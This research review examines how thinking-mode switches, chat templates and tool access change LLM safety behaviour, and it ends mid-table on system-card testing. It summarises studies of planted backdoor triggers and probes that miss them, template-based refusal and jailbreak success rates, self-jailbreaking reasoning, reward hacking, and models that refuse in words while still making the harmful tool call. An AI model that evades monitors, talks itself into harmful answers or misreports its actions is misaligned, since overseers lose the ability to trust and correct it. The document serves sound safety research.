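To test whether the data caused such failures, the researchers retrained models on altered data. Tülu 3 often denied true statements about who invented something. About 250 of its training examples correctly rejected false claims in the same format, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. Removing these examples, or adding examples that accepted true claims, reduced the error. A separate dataset of about 11,000 examples, which taught the model to challenge users, also contributed to the failure, since leaving it all out made the model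 less likely to contradict users in general.

Reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. They also persisted in Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

### What this implies for mode tokens

Mode tokens share the properties that made these accidental cues effective. A mode token usually has the same form and position in every example of its mode, and it often appears with particular data, as it did in Qwen3. If flawed examples entered the data for only one mode, the model could learn to misbehave mainly in that mode.

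That is an inference, because none of these studies trained a model with a reasoning switch on bad examples in one mode and then tested it in the other. The experiments with new tokens come closest, but the researchers created those tokens specifically to mark bad behaviour.

There is also reason to expect a weaker effect from real mode tokens. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, the code format appeared only with bad examples, whereas a real mode token also appears with a huge number of good ones. The token alone would therefore be a poor predictor of a bad answer, but the token and the subject together could predict one much better. If a developer's non-thinking data contained careless medical answers, for example, the model might give careless answers only to medical questions with thinking off. A general safety test would probably miss this, even if it were run in both modes.

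Researchers could test the idea directly by fine-tuning two copies of a hybrid model on the same bad examples, labelled as thinking in one copy and non-thinking in the other, and giving each copy good examples in the opposite mode. They would test both copies in both modes, on the subject of the bad examples and on unrelated ones. Reasoning habits leak between modes, so misbehaviour might too, which would make it more widespread but easier to detect.

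Developers can start testing before that experiment is done. They know which datasets they used for each mode, so they can write test prompts that resemble each dataset and run them in every mode. Outside testers usually don't know what was in the data, so they would have to search for the cues with a tool like SURF.

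## Evidence from inside the network

Two models can respond to a token in the same way but compute the response very differently. One might have a separate mechanism that only the token activates, while the other uses its usual mechanisms and the token shifts their computation in one direction. Researchers with a model's weights can look for this difference in its activations, or hidden states.

### Reading information and testing causes

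For each position in the text, a language model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position in the prompt can draw on all of it.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. To build one that distinguishes French from English, researchers train it on activations from sentences in both languages. If the probe works, the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can read, but the model may not be using it. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in another form.

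Activation patching tests whether a component causes an effect. For a trigger, it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, researchers give the model a prompt with the trigger and save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they spoil the trigger, so the behaviour disappears.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but restore one component's activations from the clean run.

They then calculate how much of the effect came back:

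recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) × 100%

For a trigger that changes the output language, each term is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English tokens. Researchers can also run the reverse test, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour depends on that component.

### A planted language switch

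Gaperon is a family of English–French models with two harmless triggers planted during pretraining, each made of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, have used Gaperon to study how a trigger works inside a network.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the triggers use parts of the network that already handle language. They looked at attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention part, and used patching to rank them in two ways. To find the heads that matter for a trigger, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing invented Latin phrases of the same length. To find those that matter for language in general, they left the triggers out and compared French or German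 prompts with English ones. They then measured the overlap between the top ten heads in each ranking with the Jaccard index:

J = number of heads on both lists / number of heads on either list

Across three model sizes and both languages, the lists shared three to six of their ten heads, which gives an index between 0.18 and 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through components the model already uses for language, rather than through separate ones.

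The evidence is stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made all three models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French was so common in the training data that it became a default for these models.

### Following the trigger through the layers

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time. Most rearrangements of its three words still worked about 96% of the time, but reversing them cut the rate to 69.8%. Shuffling the tokens across word boundaries nearly eliminated the effect, which suggests that the trigger needs all three words intact, though not necessarily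 in their original order.

The switch happens in three stages:

- **Layers 3 to 7** assemble the trigger. Many attention heads gather information from its tokens into the last position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
- **Layers 8 to 30** mostly carry the signal forward at that position. Attention in layer 17 may contribute about 22%, but this estimate varies a lot between prompts.
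- **The last layer** turns the signal into a preference for French words. Its feed-forward part produces about 63% of the effect.

Replacing the activations at the last position with corrupted ones removed at least about 95% of the effect at any layer tested. The signal therefore has no second route through the network. But replacing these activations isn't a practical defence, because it can also make the model write nonsense.

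The researchers also trained a probe at each layer to recognise French. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer. For triggered text, they mostly classified it as English through the middle and later layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and then switched to French at the very end. Patching showed that the signal was already present in those layers.

The standard method, corrupting the trigger with random noise, often made the model produce broken text, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The results for later layers barely changed, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. This makes the exact layer where assembly begins less certain than the overall sequence.

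### How can the probes miss a signal that uses language heads?

If the trigger works through the model's language heads, a language probe should apparently be able to detect it. The probes may fail because the trigger's signal crosses the middle of the network in an unfamiliar form and joins ordinary language processing only near the end. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French heads that Lasnier and colleagues single out for their overlap are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail most clearly.

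The two studies' results don't match exactly, though. Kulumba and colleagues found the largest contribution from attention in layer 17, not in layers 27 or 30. They also used different comparisons from Lasnier and colleagues, so nobody has yet confirmed this explanation.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the direction that separates French from English in the model's activations, but they also give a reason to doubt this. They estimated the direction from 30 pairs of translated sentences, and the pairs gave closely matching directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the French direction is poorly defined, so calling the signal orthogonal to it means little.

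Their patching results don't depend on that direction, so they still show that the probes missed a signal causing the behaviour. The probes were trained on only 60 sentences, so better ones might have found it, as a probe did with the sleeper agents' backdoor. Even so, a monitor trained on ordinary examples of a behaviour may miss the same behaviour when a token triggers it.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

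Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, split the signal into smaller pieces with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation x from a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, hⱼ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Most hⱼ are zero for any given piece of text.

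The researchers first looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or other text. They then removed the features to see whether the switch stopped working, and added them to prompts without the trigger to see whether the language changed.

Many features passed only the detection test. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from the attention, feed-forward and residual-stream parts could all detect the triggers almost perfectly, but only residual-stream features gave much control. In the best French run, removing a set of these features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding a single feature to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but interventions in that run had almost no effect.

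Removing the features for German at layer 15 cut the rate of German output from 92% to zero, but in a test across layers, adding one produced German at most 1% of the time. Gaperon's training data contained little German, which may explain the difference.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. At layer 15, they found features that could switch the language, but rebuilding the activations by itself largely broke the trigger, so they couldn't test whether the trigger used those features. At layer 26, removing features cut triggered French from 75% to 39%. The researchers still needed triggered prompts to choose and test the features, so this was only partly a blind audit.

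If a mode token is documented, an auditor could start by comparing activations with and without it. They would still need to intervene on any feature they found, because a feature that reliably marks thinking mode might play no part in how the mode changes behaviour.

All three studies examined a harmless change of language, and none examined a reasoning switch. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse mechanisms already in the model.

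### Where a model decides to refuse

The last few tokens of a chat template sit between the user's request and the model's answer. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention carries information into them from the request.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that refusal decisions depend heavily on the template region. They studied six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal length. When a request was harmful, some attention heads put less weight on the request and more on the template. In one Llama 3 head, for example, attention moved from the noun "tea" to the word "assistant".

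The researchers tested whether this mattered by running each model on a harmful request and patching in activations from a paired harmless request, either in the request or in the template. A probe at the end of the prompt then estimated whether the model would comply. Patching a few important attention heads in the template made compliance much more likely. Patching the request had much less effect in most of the models, even with many more heads patched. When the researchers patched only the template while the models were writing, the models often answered harmful requests.

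Leong and colleagues call this reliance a shortcut, but it has a less worrying interpretation. The template comes last, so it is a natural place for the model to collect its assessment of the request, and replacing the activations there would then replace that assessment. The experiment shows that the model's decision depends on those activations, but doesn't show that the user's request has no effect on it.

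Relying on the template region is still a weakness, because an attack that disrupts the assessment of harmfulness there can affect the whole answer. In Llama 3 8B, successful attacks weakened the signs of harmfulness throughout the region. The researchers therefore added a second check outside it, applying a probe trained on the template to the answer as the model wrote it. Whenever the probe detected harmful content, they pushed the activations further in the "harmful" direction, which tends to make the model refuse.

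| Model | Type of attack | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Hand-written prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Machine-generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompt refined by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hand-written prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Machine-generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt refined by another model | 56.6% | 16.2% |

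The check worked well against these attacks, but it did not remove the model's original reliance on the template. Attack rates alone don't show whether the check also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

These results matter for mode tokens because software that turns off Qwen3's thinking writes an empty reasoning block just before the answer, next to the tokens that matter most for refusal in the models Leong and colleagues studied. Changing the mode could therefore change how the model assesses a harmful request, even if no developer intended it. This is an inference, since the models they studied had no reasoning switch. If a refusal can already be detected before a reasoning model writes anything, the tokens at this point could matter more than the reasoning that follows.

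Besides position and wording, models seem to use a role's marker and the style of the text to recognise the role.

### What training adds to a reasoning model

A thinking mode could give a model new abilities or make it use abilities it already had. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities on nine pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which had not been trained to reason at length, and a thinking model built from it.

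They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they learned a direction that pushes the base model towards that step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determined which direction to apply.

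The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models the hybrid closed on three sets of mathematics problems:

gap closed = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

For four thinking models trained only with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the gap between the base and thinking models. These hybrids changed the activations for only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In the largest pair, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 69.5% for the base model to 95.5% for the hybrid, close to the thinking model's 97.2%. When the kind of step was chosen at random, the hybrids closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two pairs tested, so the result depended on using the right kind of step at the right time.

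For the other five pairs, the hybrid closed only about 11% of the gap on average. Four of those thinking models had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, and the fifth combined imitation with reinforcement learning. (The paper reports the 11% average for imitation alone, but its results give that average only with the fifth model included.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas imitation also changes the steps themselves.

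The hybrid relied heavily on the thinking model, which determined when to intervene and whose outputs supplied the training signal for the directions. The low figures for imitation could also reflect weaknesses in the method, as the researchers acknowledge. The evidence for the title's claim is therefore strongest for reinforcement learning on mathematics.

The claim fits Qwen3 less well because its training included imitation, as it did in the five pairs with low recovery. Still, if a base model already has some of the steps, that would help explain why reasoning can appear in an answer when thinking is switched off.

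### The assistant axis

Whether a mode changes the model's character is a separate question. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how close it is to its usual Assistant persona. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and to answer 240 questions under several prompts for each role. They averaged the activations over the answers, and defined the axis as

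v = average for the default Assistant − average across the roles

Consultants, reviewers and analysts lie near the Assistant end of this direction, and ghosts, bards and hermits lie far from it. The direction is close to the one along which the roles vary most, and the roles' positions along that main direction are very similar in all three models.

Pushing the models' activations away from the Assistant end of the axis made them invent human backstories and names more readily. Pushing the activations towards that end made the models give fewer harmful answers to prompts that told them to adopt a harmful character.

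Models also moved along the axis in ordinary conversation. They stayed near the Assistant end when simulated users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position τ on the axis and corrected an activation h whenever it fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

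In two of the models, this cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% with almost no loss on tests of ability. (Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its own summary.)

#### Persona or working style?

The axis can partly distinguish a change of persona from a change of working style. The models stayed near the Assistant end for both coding and editing, which call for different styles, but moved away from it when playing a ghost. However, requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved them away, so a shift along the axis doesn't prove that the model's values have changed.

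A mode could also change a model's values while barely moving it along the axis. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Across all the roles, position correlated with later harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation.

Lu and colleagues didn't test whether a reasoning switch moves a model along the axis. They turned Qwen3's thinking mode off, and the other two models had no reasoning training. Researchers could test this by asking the same Qwen3 model identical questions in both modes and comparing its positions. They should measure only the visible answers, because reasoning text could shift the average just by being a different kind of writing.

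*Many Are My Names* suggests a second measurement, based on two groups of features. Role-play personas share a core of trait and identity features with the Assistant, but this core was absent when a model wrote a character in a story. Features linked to immersion in a character were strongly active in both role-play and stories and almost absent from ordinary Assistant answers. If thinking mode only changes how the Assistant works, the core features should stay active and the immersion features should stay mostly inactive. If the immersion features became active whenever thinking was switched on, that would point to a separate persona.

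## Tests of released models with one setting changed

Researchers can also test a released model by sending it the same prompts under two settings and comparing the answers. Because the weights and prompts stay the same, any difference in the answers must come from the setting, from something that changes along with it, or from chance.

Changing one setting can change quite a lot else about the output. Answers in one mode may be longer and more detailed, which can make them look more harmful to a judge even if the model was equally willing to help in both modes. Turning thinking off may also leave some reasoning in the answer, as happened in the fine-tuning experiments.

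Errors by the judge, usually another language model, matter most when they differ between modes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of prompts in both modes, and the judge misses a tenth of the harmful answers in one mode and a fifth in the other. The measured rates would be 36% and 32%, a four-point gap caused only by the judge's errors.

### Thinking on and off in four models

Ri and colleagues measured both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Of their 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. Most of their 2,885 harmless prompts sounded dangerous. Four classifiers labelled every answer, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three labelled it as one. To switch thinking off, the researchers made the model answer immediately, with no reasoning.

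| Model | Harmful compliance, thinking on | Over-refusal, thinking on | Main effect of turning thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | Complies more with both kinds of prompt |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | Complies more with both |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | Complies more with both |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 44.9% | Refuses more of both |

Thinking changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Where it did, it made a model more willing or less willing to comply with harmful and harmless prompts alike, so no model improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. A tester who used only harmful prompts would conclude that thinking makes gpt-oss safer and the other three models more dangerous, while one who used only harmless prompts would rank the modes the other way round.

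Of these four models, only Qwen3-8B was trained to answer without reasoning. For the others, an empty reasoning block is an unfamiliar input, so their results show the effect of forcing them to skip reasoning, not how a supported mode behaves. Some of the changed outcomes are probably noise, since a prompt that a model refuses about half the time can easily get mostly refusals in one batch of 32 answers and mostly compliance in another.

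#### How early the outcome is predictable

The researchers then trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using only the model's hidden state at the first token of its reasoning. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. A similar probe that used the text of the first token instead did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, close to the template tokens that Leong and colleagues found refusal depends on.

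An early prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided. If reasoning reliably led to refusal on one kind of prompt, a probe could predict the refusal by recognising that kind of prompt, even though the reasoning caused it. Ri and colleagues also point out that some prompts are so clear that an early decision is fine.

Two further experiments are harder to explain away. In the first, the researchers stopped the reasoning partway and sampled eight answers from that point. They scored the disagreement among the answers as

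4q(1 − q)

where q is the share that refused. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 for full agreement. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what a model would score if one answer in twenty differed from the rest.

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for changes of direction within the reasoning, such as a passage that leans towards helping and then raises a safety concern. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning traces contained at least one. The researchers sampled 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it, and found no significant difference for 71% to 92% of the changes. When a change had an effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested. Reasoning therefore seldom alters a safety decision in these models.

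Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point didn't help much either, because it barely changed their behaviour. Methods meant to make them reason about safety mostly made them refuse more. One of these, ThinkSafe, cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%.

### Why studies of Qwen3 disagree

Qwen3 was trained with a switch that turns thinking on or off, and it comes in many sizes, so it is well suited to testing whether thinking makes a model more dangerous. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions.

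Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found that turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers at every model size they tested. They used 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and classified the answers with Llama Guard 3. The share rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion one and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion one.

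They blame most harmful answers in thinking mode on what they call self-jailbreak. The model's reasoning first identifies the request as harmful, then justifies answering it. In more than half of these cases, the justification was that a warning would make the answer acceptable.

Self-jailbreak can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-billion-parameter model gave about three quarters as many harmful answers with thinking off as with it on, even though it then had no reasoning block to change course in. Results from Ri and colleagues also suggest that a trace can contain a change of direction that has no effect on the answer, so finding one before a harmful answer doesn't show that it caused that answer.

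*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found that models were riskier with thinking on, using HEx-PHI, a set of direct harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and answers rated 3 or more counted as harmful.

| Qwen3 model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Mathematics accuracy, off | Mathematics accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
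| 4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| 8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 43.1% |
| 32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 11.7% | 42.9% |
| 30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

Yan and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between reasoning ability and safety, but the last row doesn't fit that well. With thinking on, the 30B-A3B model hardly improved at mathematics, yet its rate of harmful answers nearly doubled, so the loss of safety apparently didn't depend on solving problems better.

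They also found a possible mechanism in the 4-billion-parameter model. With thinking off, some attention heads focused on the empty reasoning block when the model began answering a harmful request. Disabling these heads weakened the internal signs of refusal more than disabling random heads did. The empty block therefore seems to be one of the places where the model prepares a refusal, as well as a signal to skip reasoning. This supports the earlier inference that changing the text just before the answer could affect safety, although the researchers measured the effect with a probe rather than by counting refusals.

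Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found a different pattern, in which thinking made the smallest Qwen3 model riskier, the mid-sized models safer and the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier. They suggest that reasoning helps once a model is capable enough to recognise bad intent, but that very capable models help too readily. For the test, they selected 1,128 requests from existing collections, balancing them across six subjects and three levels of severity. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 3 for risk and, separately, for how easily someone could act on it.

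The evidence for the reversal at the largest size comes from one model. That model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parameters are active for each token, but so does the 30B-A3B model, which had the best overall safety score of the 19 models in the study. Something specific to the largest model's training could explain its result as well as its size does.

#### Comparing the prompts and the judges

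The conflict is sharpest for the mid-sized models, since all of these researchers tested some of them.

| Researchers | Prompts | Judge | What counts against the model | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Mostly disguised requests | Vote of four classifiers | Any answer that isn't a refusal | Worse at 8B |
| Mao and colleagues | Disguised requests | Llama Guard 3 | Harmful content | Worse at 8B, 14B and 32B |
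| Yan and colleagues | Direct requests | GPT-4.1 | A rating of 3 or more out of 5 | Worse at 4B, 8B, 32B and 30B-A3B |
| Gao and colleagues | Requests balanced by severity | GPT-4o | Ratings for risk and ease of use | Better in mid-sized models |

Disguised prompts can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yan and colleagues used direct prompts and still found thinking riskier. The scoring may matter more. If thinking added many mildly harmful answers and removed a few very harmful ones, the share of harmful answers would go up while the average severity went down. The mix of prompts could also matter, since the set Gao and colleagues used deliberately includes low-severity requests, to which a thoughtful answer might be safe.

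The choice of judge has a large effect. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 85.7% of WildJailbreak prompts according to Ri and colleagues, while Mao and colleagues counted 41.4% of its answers as harmful. The samples and settings weren't identical, but most of the difference probably comes from what they counted. A harmless story written in response to a disguised request counts as compliance but not as harm. The 44-point difference between these two scores for the same mode is several times the 6-point difference that Mao and colleagues found between the modes.

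On balance, the evidence suggests that thinking makes Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters more likely to help with harmful requests. It doesn't support a general rule about reasoning, because gpt-oss-20b showed the opposite effect. It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from a loss of judgement and how much from a general willingness to answer, since only Ri and colleagues ran the same mode comparison on harmless prompts. Giving all the judges the same set of answers, collected in both modes, could resolve much of the disagreement with little effort.

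### Failures in the visible answer

Refusal is only one way in which modes can differ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, looked at the quality of the final answer in models that accept images. They sent 2,415 prompts, each with an image, to 25 model configurations in both modes, and had another model check the visible answers for four failures:

- working notes or self-correction left in the answer
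- needless repetition
- claims that contradict each other
- a show of reasoning that doesn't support the conclusion

All 25 configurations failed more often with thinking off, and in 17 the gap was more than 20 points.

| Model | Answers with a failure, thinking off | Answers with a failure, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 49.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.8% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.1% | 3.6% |
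| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Much of this gap comes from where the model puts its reasoning. In thinking mode, it can put its working notes in a separate block, which the researchers didn't score, but with thinking off it can only put them in the answer. For Kimi K2.6, working notes appeared in 47.4% of non-thinking answers and 0.1% of thinking ones. Contradictions and empty shows of reasoning stayed below 1% in both modes. The result mostly measures leakage again, in newer models and on a larger scale.

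The choice of prompts also favours thinking mode. Wang and colleagues built the test from prompts that had exposed failures, paying particular attention to difficult non-thinking answers. They present it as a stress test, so the figures don't measure failure rates in everyday use. The judge model, Seed-2.0-Pro, was also one of the models tested and had one of the lowest failure rates with thinking off.

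Answer length explains only part of the difference. Longer answers failed more often in both modes, but even among the longest sixth of correct answers, about 56% failed with thinking off and 22% with it on.

Training that rewards only correct answers can widen the gap. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way, the failure rate in its non-thinking answers rose from 36.8% to 44.3%. When they added a small penalty for the four failures, the rate fell to 30.0% instead, and accuracy was about the same. The reward hacking that Gan and colleagues found is similar.

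Turning thinking on can reduce some kinds of error and increase others. *IndustryCode* (2026) tested ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 on programming tasks from industry. With thinking on, reasoning failures fell from 11.8% to 0.8%, but misreadings of the problem rose from 15.0% to 30.4%, and failures to stick to the constraints in the prompt ("context confusion") rose from 1.9% to 29.2%. A customer who needs a program to follow a strict specification could reasonably prefer the non-thinking mode, even though it makes more reasoning errors.

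### Removing parts of the chat template

Testers can also leave the mode unchanged and remove parts of the template around the conversation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They sent harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, first with the full template, then without the markers for the start and end of text, then without the role markers, and finally with no template.

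They ran the same tests after distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's token probabilities. The distillation data came from a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. This table gives harmful compliance rates for the models distilled with their normal chat template.

| Model | Version | Full template | No start and end markers | No role markers | No template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
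| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Distilled | 39.8% | 25.8% | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Distilled | 19.6% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Distilled | 30.8% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 32.8% |

Every removal made the original models comply with more harmful requests, though the size of the increase varied a lot. Removing part of the template sometimes had a larger effect than removing all of it. Qwen2.5 complied with almost half of the requests when its role markers were removed, but with only a third when the whole template was removed. An incomplete conversation format may disrupt a model's behaviour more than plain text does, but the study didn't establish the cause.

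Distillation removed most of the template's protection. The original Llama model was nearly three times as likely to comply without its template, while the distilled one complied equally often with or without it. The other two distilled models also behaved much the same with the full template as with none. Since the training data was harmless, a developer would have had little reason to expect this.

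Distilling the models on plain text and using the chat template only afterwards did less damage. The harmful compliance rate with the full template was then 29.8% for Llama, 14.3% for Gemma and 17.8% for Qwen. Lyu and colleagues similarly found, with safety prompts, that fine-tuning did most of its harm under the template used in training. The Llama results are erratic, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. When Budathoki and colleagues kept the small model on plain text and changed only the larger model's template, Llama's rate dropped from 29.8% to 11.4%.

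A mistake in the serving software can remove part of a template, and a safety test that uses only the correct template won't show how the model behaves without that part.

### The same request in chat and with tools

A model with tools can do harm by acting as well as by giving information. Testers who compare a chatbot with an agent usually change several things at once, because the agent has different instructions, a set of tools and often a longer task.

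In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated some of these changes. They sent unchanged harmful requests from AgentHarm, a test for agents, to eight open-weight models under several conditions. The first was ordinary chat without tools. The second added a system prompt that described the model as an agent and encouraged tool use, but still provided no tools. The third made the relevant tools visible but instructed the model to reply in words. The fourth instructed it to call a tool. The table shows refusal rates.

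| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
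| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Describing the model as an agent had little effect. Refusals fell in all eight models once tools were visible, and fell again when the instructions asked for a tool call. The request was the same throughout, so a longer or more complicated task can't explain the drop. The tool format is enough to cause a large drop, though the experiment doesn't show how much further a long task would reduce refusals.

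The size of the first drop is less certain because the method of measurement changed. Without tools, the researchers used a classifier to judge the text of the answer, while with tools they checked whether the model had called the harmful function. This change could account for part of the difference between the second and third columns, but not for the further drop in the last column. Descriptions of the tools also make the prompt longer, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of having tools available.

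Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the models' hidden states whether a request was harmful, with or without tools. With tools, however, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the models refused it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a weaker internal refusal signal during tool use in four of five models. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so the weaker signal is only part of the explanation.

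#### Refusing in words while making the call

Some models refuse a request in words but still make the harmful tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls made by open-weight models came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. The model had already issued the call when it declined the request. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times under prompts that encouraged tool use, and it attempted the forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79.3%). Some of the calls may have been exploratory steps before the model settled on refusing, but that matters little to the person affected if the software runs the call automatically.

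A tester who reads only the text would count all of these cases as successful refusals, which is a serious problem for evaluating agents. *Behavior Beyond Text* used 2,304 prompts and found that the gap in some cases reached 66% of the requests a model had refused in chat.

Training a model to refuse in words can reduce harmful tool calls, but not reliably. *Before Retrieval Begins* includes a small pilot that fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers, none involving tools. In some models, harmful tool calls became less common and harmless ones continued as before. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of tool calls on harmless requests fell to 80.7%. The researchers trained each model only once, so the differences between models could partly be chance.

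Rodríguez and colleagues turned thinking off wherever they could, so that each decision would appear directly in the output. But many agents reason before they act, and thinking makes some models more willing to comply and others less. A developer therefore can't use the study's refusal rates to predict how the same models would behave with both tools and thinking on.

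## What developers and evaluators report testing in each mode

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on their tests and results. Customers need to know which mode the developer tested to tell whether a safety score applies to the mode they use.

The table shows the settings used for some of the main results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The first three rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the fourth from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card. OpenAI published the GPT-5.2 results, and Forkast reported the one for GPT-6 Astra. The last two rows come from OpenAI's (2025) tests of Anthropic's models.

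| Test | Model | Reasoning setting behind the headline figure | Tools and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Claude Fable 5.1 | On (the only setting offered) | With and without the system prompt of claude.ai |
| Harmful requests | Claude Opus 5 | On and off, combined | With and without the system prompt of claude.ai |
| Exploiting known Firefox flaws | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported with the result | Runs code in a container |
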